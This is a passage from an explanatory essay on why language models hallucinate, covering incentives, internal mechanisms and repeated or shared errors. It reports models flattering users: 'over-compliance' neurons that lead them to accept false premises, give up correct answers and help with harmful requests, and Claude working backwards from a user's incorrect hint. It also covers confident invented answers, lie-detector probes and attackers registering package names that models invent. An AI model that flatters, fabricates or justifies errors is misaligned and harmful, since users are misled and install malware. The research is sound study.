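| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With the rubric, the check improved every score. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive, though, because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when wrong answers aren't penalized, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

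The models responded to the stated penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly with no instructions and 46% when told that abstaining earned nothing, so it had been holding back some correct answers. But the models still answered too often when wrong answers were penalized. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

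The check works only if the model's wrong answers vary. A model that gives the same wrong date twice will pass it.

### One answer or many tries

Someone taking an exam that allows one answer per question should behave differently from someone searching for the answer. Suppose the evidence gives four possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With one graded attempt, the best policy is to always give the most likely answer, which is right 40% of the time. Picking an answer at random in proportion to those probabilities would be right only 30% of the time, since 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3.

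A searcher with a reliable test should go down the list, which takes two tries on average and at most four. Repeating the most likely answer would never work in 60% of cases. Even someone who drew answers at random in the same proportions, without keeping track of misses, would find the right one in four tries on average.

Scoring models on single answers therefore encourages them to concentrate on one candidate, which makes them worse at searching. It has no such effect when the candidates are equally likely. Any date is an equally good guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, so rewarded guessing is consistent with the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave, but it would also have been consistent with the same date three times. If the model slightly favours one answer, rewarded guessing predicts that it will repeat that answer, whereas search predicts that it will try another after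 a miss.

A failed attempt is also more useful in some tasks than in others. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, says that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might not work are useful in tasks such as coding new features. A programmer can run the code and discard what fails, but someone who asks for a fact usually has no ready way to check the answer.

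### Alexander's "shameless guesses"

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular version of this view in March 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. At school he guessed on multiple-choice tests but never on short-answer questions, even though "Thomas Edison" would have been right for perhaps 10% of questions about who invented something. An invented essay on the cotton gin might have had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, which is still better than leaving the answer blank. He didn't guess because being wrong would have been embarrassing, and he argues that AIs have no shame. He therefore thinks the interesting question is why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and he answers that companies reduce hallucination in post-training.

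Alexander says that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. This describes most benchmarks well, but it isn't quite true of pretraining. The training loss for each token is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Any probability it puts on wrong tokens is unavailable for the right one, so misplaced confidence raises the loss. Pretraining therefore rewards guessing with accurate odds. Confident errors arise when the program draws a wrong guess and prints it as a plain statement.

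He also writes that when researchers observe an AI during a hallucination, it "activates features related to deception" and so fails a lie detector test. He names no study. He may have had in mind work by Hendrycks and colleagues, which he described in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that seemed to represent truth and could serve as a "makeshift lie detector". But as he explains it, the method compares a model told to answer truthfully with one told to lie, and a model that hallucinates hasn't been told to lie.

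A detector of this kind might respond to falsehood, fiction or low confidence as well as to deception. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* investigates this by applying a similar detector to Mistral-7B across a range of requests, including unanswerable questions. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet show that any such detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people sincerely believe both. An internal difference therefore doesn't show that a model "knows" it is making something up.

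Alexander's claim about deception is unproven, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He considered calling hallucinations lies but dropped the idea because the model has no better answer to hide.

### Can a language model abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer always computes a next token and cannot withhold one, so they think it is wrong to say that it guesses instead of abstaining. On their account, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, and nothing inside it corresponds to not knowing. Better incentives might then make the model output "I don't know" more often, but only in contexts resembling those where it had learned to.

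Their evidence is a system called the Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answers against a structured database and forces it to abstain if an answer fails. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answers got through. This shows that an outside check can be enough, but not that one is necessary, because a filter that passes only answers already in a correct database will block false answers from any model.

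A model that must output something can still output "I don't know." GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The consistency check suggests that abstentions can also track what a model doesn't know. It reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by only 7. If the abstentions had been unrelated to ignorance, GPT-5 would have lost right and wrong answers in nearly equal numbers. The check used only the model's own answers and its comparison of them. *Do I Know This Entity?* provides more direct evidence. It found internal signals of whether a model recognizes a person or film, and showed that changing them could make the model refuse or hallucinate.

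The objection is still partly right, because none of these methods guarantees that a model will abstain whenever it should, and someone who can't tolerate any false answers needs an outside test. But Ackermann and Emanuilov also accept that incentives may reduce how often models guess, which is most of what Kalai and colleagues claim incentives can do.

### How often current models guess

If the transformer design fixed the rate of guessing, leading models should all guess at similar rates on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measured these rates with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall that began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The models can't search the web, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

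The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it got partly right or declined to answer. "Hallucination" here means a false answer, whether or not the training data supported it. Lucky guesses count as right answers, so the rate somewhat understates how much a model guesses.

The results for autumn 2026 use a revised set of questions and each model's highest effort setting. The first four come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the last two from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

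| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Given the same instructions, one leading model guesses wrongly roughly fifteen times as often as another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only guess. The rate can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the earlier questions fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

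The spread shows that developers can change how much a model guesses, but not that scoring caused the differences between these models, since their training differed in many other ways. It also shows the limits of instructions. The prompt already states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, yet on the questions they didn't get right, four of these six models gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining at least half the time.

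Sometimes abstaining does lower accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the earlier questions, Argon guessed far less than its competitors, but its accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model. The penalty for errors can then determine which model scores best. Carbon got 58% of the revised questions right and about 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5's scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude scores higher if errors aren't penalized, but Carbon does if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds.

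These percentages don't carry over to other questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier set and 4% on the revised one. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. The article also reports that Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% on its own, deliberately difficult questions.

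Artificial Analysis has also done something close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, by making its main ranking account for guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a quarter wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, one more wrong guess lowers the index about twice as much as one more right guess raises it. By the break-even rule, such a model should answer only when it is more than about 67% confident.

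## The case for treating hallucination as a patterned failure

Incentives may explain why a model guesses at all, but not which questions will prompt a guess or what the guess will be. On the patterned-failure view, both depend on specific mechanisms inside the model. Someone who understood those mechanisms could predict many hallucinations, and calling them chance events would explain little. The view is compatible with the incentive account, because training could have built the mechanisms. It conflicts more sharply with the exploration view, because repeated attempts aren't a search if a fault pushes them all in the same direction.

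### Familiar names and missing facts

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it answers. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognizable concept. They strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs to see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the results of using this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

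To the researchers' surprise, the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question and pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. When a question is about someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to name his sport.

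The researchers tested this account by strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Weakening the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features also made it hallucinate. The reverse test, on the question about Jordan, gave mixed results. Weakening the "known answer" features sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, but strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

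The mechanism can misfire without any intervention, because Claude can recognize a name without having the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by him too.

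Whether the model answers is therefore separate from what it answers. The decision to answer follows a pattern, and we can predict that it will be wrong most often for names the model has seen many times without learning much about them. The answer itself is a guess, though an informed one, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. The exploration view applies only to the guess, and even the guess may not vary much. If the model repeatedly answers chess for Batkin, that answer is arbitrary, but it isn't a random sample of sports.

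*Do I Know This Entity?*, which studied another family of models, found recognition signals that probably date from pretraining. It located them with a tool trained on the base model, and the same signals affected the chat model's refusals, so post-training seems to have attached refusal to a signal that was already there. The signals also disrupt the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a person or film to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

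Neither study shows what share of hallucinations this mechanism causes. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The mechanism also doesn't explain errors such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which involve no name or missing fact.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

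Other researchers have looked for the cause in individual neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model they kept 1,000 questions it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 it answered wrongly all ten times. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the words of the answer and trained a classifier to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. The training penalized reliance on many neurons, so the classifier used only between 1 and 35 in every 100,000.

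On new trivia questions, the classifier identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Classifiers built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 56% to 68%. Results varied more on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, lower than the classifier built on randomly chosen neurons scored.

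Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises (one model described the feathers of cats), followed misleading text, abandoned a right answer when the user objected, and helped with harmful requests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, apparently in percentage points per unit of scaling. The effect is therefore modest, and it sometimes reversed at high factors.

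Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means saying something false. Guessing would then be one result of a broader tendency. The classifiers also worked on the base models, so this tendency seems to start in pretraining.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The classifiers worked again. For Gemma, the probability that the classifier ranked a random hallucination above a random correct answer was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions. These classifiers used nine and eight of the model's 348,160 neurons, respectively. On a set of web questions, the probability was only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

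The intervention on the nine neurons is harder to interpret. Switching them off lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Only about one percentage point of the drop is therefore specific to the chosen neurons, and removing a cause of hallucination should have raised accuracy. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, which may explain part of the drop. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, so the intervention looks more like a small general disturbance than a way to control hallucination.

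The chosen neurons aren't unique either. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had ignored, and none appeared in all three sets. Yet a classifier trained on trivia could detect hallucinations about biomedicine. The pattern seems to be real but spread over many neurons, any few of which can substitute for the rest. This is enough to show that hallucinations have an internal signature, but it doesn't identify a small part of the model that could be removed to stop them.

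### Confident errors about known facts

A model that lacks a fact can only guess or abstain, so errors about facts it can produce elsewhere are better evidence of a fault. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They counted a fact as known if the model answered a plain question correctly in all six attempts. Then they added an introduction to the question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and recorded when the answer became wrong.

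They also measured how certain the model was, for instance by the probability of the answer's first token. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Instruction tuning made models more certain of their errors. In Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before instruction tuning and at least 0.9 after it. The largest model they tested, Gemma 2 27B, was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

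These errors were not just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's introduction with a story about two students taking a test, and checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen groups of its errors. (Overlap here means the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either.)

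Sampling again is a poor way to fix this kind of error. If the first token of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, answers that begin any other way, including the right one, make up only about a tenth of samples on average. Changing the wording is more useful, since the plain question had produced the right answer every time. Because repeated answers mostly agree, a check that looks for disagreement between them misses many of these errors. Of three methods for abstaining when a model seems uncertain, comparing sampled answers left the most errors.

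*HACK*, a later paper by the same group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), measured how common errors about known facts are. Changes of wording made three models give wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear when asked plainly, but as the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

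They then used steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity. The adjustment was the average difference between the activity behind right answers and the activity behind wrong ones. It contains no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors about facts the models had never got right, so most errors of both kinds remained. The gap supports the distinction between ignorance and failed recall, though the 5% to 7% suggests that the models contained some of the facts counted as unknown.

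The errors were largely specific to each model. Among questions that two models were both able to answer correctly, the overlap between the ones they got wrong was only 9% to 16%, compared with 29% to 47% for a single model under two different kinds of prompt. A list of one model's errors would therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### Reasoning against priors

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models go wrong because a common association overrides what the question says. In one example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk" because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

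Their theory treats the model as choosing between two paths, a shortcut and the path the question requires. Let π_s and π* be how common the two are in the training text, and let c_s and c* be how strongly each leads to its own answer. Then

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (π_s / π*) × (c_s / c*),

where ≳ means "at least roughly". The theory takes c_s to be no smaller than c*, so if the shortcut is 20 times as common in training, its answer is at least about 20 times as probable. But this version also assumes that the wording of the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two paths, and shifting those odds is exactly what understanding the question would do. Hu and colleagues treat it as a special case, for associations that rarely occur together in training. They also give a version in which the prompt can shift the odds by a limited amount.

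The experiments don't depend on the theory. Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists except for one fact that rules one of them out. A simple example asks whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Einstein or Fermi. The models had to choose without searching the web. Separate questions tested whether they knew the relevant facts about each scientist. If a model answers the questions about both scientists correctly and still chooses the wrong person, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

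| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate, both facts known | Error rate, at least one not known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
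| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, the models had learned both facts in more than half of the cases where they made errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, errors almost disappeared, and six settings had none. The models could compare facts given in the prompt but often failed to use the right ones from memory.

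Ignorance still matters more than Hu and colleagues suggest. They point out that models got both factual questions wrong in at most 5.5% of errors, but missing one fact may be enough to cause a failure. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rate was about six times as high when the model got at least one of the factual questions wrong. The study counts one answer per question, so it doesn't show whether a model would repeat a mistake. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have inflated its scores.

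The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every model made fewer errors on those, so the shortcut isn't simply a preference for famous people. Hu and colleagues conclude that it comes from particular associations, such as between a person and a prize. This is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the models' training data, so the link to frequency remains an inference.

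Another 500 everyday questions had the decisive fact in the prompt. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model must choose between walking over and towing the trailer there. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Many people would call these reasoning errors rather than hallucinations, since the answers contain no invented facts. They count as hallucinations here because Hu and colleagues include answers that contradict the prompt.

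Repeated sampling does little to detect these mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B on the scientist questions, three uncertainty-based methods ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one only 53% to 58% of the time. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles did so 99% of the time.

### Fallbacks in older models

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) described hallucination as one of several things a model does when it runs out of facts. The study asked models to list more items than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. After giving the right answers, a model could repeat itself, produce "degenerate" text that rephrases or follows a monotonous pattern, or make up new items.

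Weak models mostly repeated themselves, but models made things up more as they gained parameters (weights), were pretrained for longer or were instruction-tuned. For questions about fictitious people, the share of made-up items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Within a single answer the order was reversed, with Pythia 12B nearly always listing the correct items first, then false ones, and then repeating itself. Chance alone would not produce such a regular sequence.

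In these tests, raising the temperature broke up the repetition and widened the range of candidates, which is consistent with the exploration view. But most of the new candidates were wrong, and the outputs contained more hallucinations and fewer correct items.

Ivgi and colleagues concluded that fallbacks were unavoidable in the models of the time, though even then Llama 3 often changed the subject when told to list only what it was sure of. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini's many abstentions now show that a model can decline to answer instead of falling back. The later work on confident errors also complicates the idea that hallucination is a response to uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues had noted that once a model settles on a fallback, it may give the next token a very high probability, so a confident output can hide earlier uncertainty. That could explain a confidently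 invented list item, but it explains the Arctic fox example less naturally, because the model had the right answer.

### How one error leads to others

Because a model continues from its own text, an early mistake becomes part of its input. Researchers call the result "snowballing". Simhi and colleagues describe in *HACK* how a model that has given a wrong answer may then produce increasingly elaborate false explanations for it, even when it has knowledge that contradicts them.

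Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime, and the model starts with "Yes". Text that begins this way usually continues with reasons, so the model may add that 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself, and that 7 doesn't go into it. But 91 is 7 × 13, and the same model might answer correctly if asked what 7 × 13 is. If it had tried the divisors before answering, it would not have had a wrong answer to justify.

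Anthropic observed something similar when a user gave Claude a hard calculation and an incorrect hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, finding intermediate steps that would lead to it.

In snowballing, a model treats its earlier error as established text and becomes more likely to make similar errors, whereas a searcher that remembers a miss avoids repeating it. The three false statements about 91 are one failed attempt and its consequences, so counting them as separate trials would overstate how much the model had explored.

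### Can a fault be a source of variation?

A defender of the exploration view can accept all these mechanisms and reply that a process with definite causes can still supply variation. Mutation, Kronfeldner's example of undirected variation, has chemical causes, but evolution can use it because different organisms receive different mutations. A computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule and can still drive a good search.

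This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that finding a mechanism settles the question. It applies best to the known-name misfire, which lets the model answer when it lacks the fact but doesn't determine which answer it gives. Repeated attempts could therefore, in principle, produce different candidates for a test to sort. Whether they do in practice depends on how often models repeat the same wrong answers.

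The reply is much weaker for confident errors, where nearly every draw gives the same result, and weaker still for shortcuts. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, but a shortcut leads towards the most common association in the training text, and a discovery usually requires an uncommon one. Suppressing shortcuts would therefore seem to hinder exploration very little. The case is less clear for the over-compliance neurons, because we would first need to know whether creative writing relies on the same parts of the model.

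## Do models repeat the same unsupported guesses?

If hallucinations were random trials, a model's wrong answers would change when someone repeated the question, different models would make different mistakes, and the errors would disappear once the program stopped choosing tokens at random. The evidence supports the first two predictions for some errors and goes against the third.

How much a model explores when it guesses at random depends on how widely it spreads its probability over different answers. A die loaded to land on six nine times out of ten is still random, but rolling it again rarely gives a new result.

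### Measuring the spread

The best-known measure of this is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. Researchers ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups. Counting different wordings instead would exaggerate the spread, because a model can word one answer in many ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

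The three sentences about Paris form one group, so their entropy is zero. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three groups of one answer each, so their entropy is log 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible for three answers. Researchers often call such arbitrary answers confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes them as answers a model gives without enough knowledge, so they can contradict each other from one attempt to the next.

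Three answers are weak evidence of how widely the guesses vary, though. A model that chose evenly among all 365 dates would give three different dates 99% of the time, but one that chose evenly among only ten would still do so 72% of the time.

Semantic entropy also can't detect a wrong answer that never changes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy ranked the wrong answer as more suspect 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors, depending on the model and the questions, but only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones, which is about what chance would give or worse. It can do worse than chance because some right answers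 vary in meaning across samples, while self-consistent errors by definition don't.

The definition of self-consistent is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer with 95% probability each time, all 15 samples will agree only 46% of the time. Many errors counted as inconsistent may therefore be mostly repetitions of one wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, a growing share of their errors will be ones that asking again can't fix.

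Later methods improve on semantic entropy without fully solving this problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* estimates the spread from the model's internal state, without sampling many answers. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, because paraphrases don't always fit neatly into one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) targets cases where semantic entropy is low even though the answer is wrong, and reports an average improvement of more than 13% in detecting them. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer and used that model's internal activity as further evidence. For one Llama model's self-consistent errors on science questions, this raised the score from 73% to 83% for a detector trained on different questions.

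### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The made-up names are useful for studying repetition because anyone can look them up in the registry.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, between one and nine times for 18%, and never for 39%.

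A single recurrence probability for all invented names can't explain both peaks. A name with a 92% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten about 43% of the time, but it would almost never be absent from all ten. Models must therefore produce some invented names in nearly every run and others only rarely. Frequently repeated names are also overrepresented in the sample, because a name that a model produces often is more likely to be included. The 43% therefore describes the hallucinations a user is likely to meet, and the share among all the names a model could invent would be lower.

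These names are useful to attackers because they recur, which lets an attacker predict which ones to register. Anyone with an email address can add a package to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many coding questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and upload malware under one of them. When a programmer later asks a similar question and gets the same name, the install command works, so checking that the package exists no longer helps.

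The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested this in January 2024 with a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models had repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. The count doesn't show how many of those downloads came from people following a model's advice.

Attacks so far seem to be rare. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in the same way in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names had become real packages, at least one of which contained malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries had since removed.

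The names of invented people may follow a similar pattern, but the evidence is much weaker. In June 2026, Techdirt republished an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a website that had quoted EFF experts who don't exist, including Sarah Chen, Javier Morales and Emma Rodriguez. "Sarah Chen" will be familiar to people who read a lot of AI-written text, and models tend to choose from a narrow range when asked to invent things. But the article lists six different names and doesn't count how often any of them recurs.

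### When different models make the same mistake

Different models may make different guesses even if each one repeats its own. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, when the correct year is 2001). The guesses were still related, since all three titles were about algorithms or machine learning, Kalai's field.

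Package names show the same mixture on a larger scale. In Churilov's study, two models shared on average only 22% of their combined invented names. But all five models invented the same 104 names, and this small set accounts for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages.

More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials or extended the same naming conventions too far. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

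Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found that how often models invent the same crate, or package for the Rust programming language, depends on the kind of error. The average overlap between models was 44% when they mistook part of Rust's standard library for a separate crate, and 16% for other invented names. This makes sense if a shared confusion leads models to the same name, while a lack of knowledge leaves them guessing.

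However, some of the agreement may come from how the researchers extracted names from the code. Five of the ten most frequent "hallucinated" names are standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell. The extra "t" looks like a misread tab character, a mistake that would affect every model in the same way.

Studies of multiple-choice questions find much more agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and asked how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

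| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even those from different companies with different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

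These figures probably overstate how often models would make up the same thing unprompted. A multiple-choice question supplies the wrong answers, and one of them is often particularly tempting. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question where the official answer is B but every model chose D. If D is right, all of them are counted as making the same mistake. This could partly explain why accurate models agree more, since a larger share of their supposed errors would be correct answers marked wrong.

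Exact agreement seems to be less common when models have to write their own answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. We can't compare this figure directly with the 60%, because its denominator includes questions that Llama answered correctly. Still, the low overlap suggests that a second model's self-consistent errors are often different, which is why adding one helped with detection.

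Polling several models therefore helps only in some situations. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this means little with so few possible answers, since 15 blind guessers would include the right answer to a four-option question 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

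Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a more different second model may not help much. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found correlations of almost exactly 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way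 of reading the verdicts, shared errors were slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Because the models judged ready-made claims, the study shows how often they accept the same falsehood, but not how often they would invent it.

### Taking away the randomness

The temperature formula would divide by zero at a setting of 0, so programs use greedy decoding instead, taking the most probable token every time. This removes the random draw, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

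Suppose a model gives 3 July a probability of 2% as someone's birthday and gives every other date a lower probability. At a temperature of 1, it will give a variety of dates, nearly all wrong. At a temperature of 0, it will answer "3 July" every time. If that date is wrong, removing the randomness has not removed the hallucination. Repetition at zero temperature is therefore no evidence that the model has a fixed belief, since even a slight preference produces it.

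The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that greedy decoding can also reinforce false associations from training and let an early error lead to further errors.

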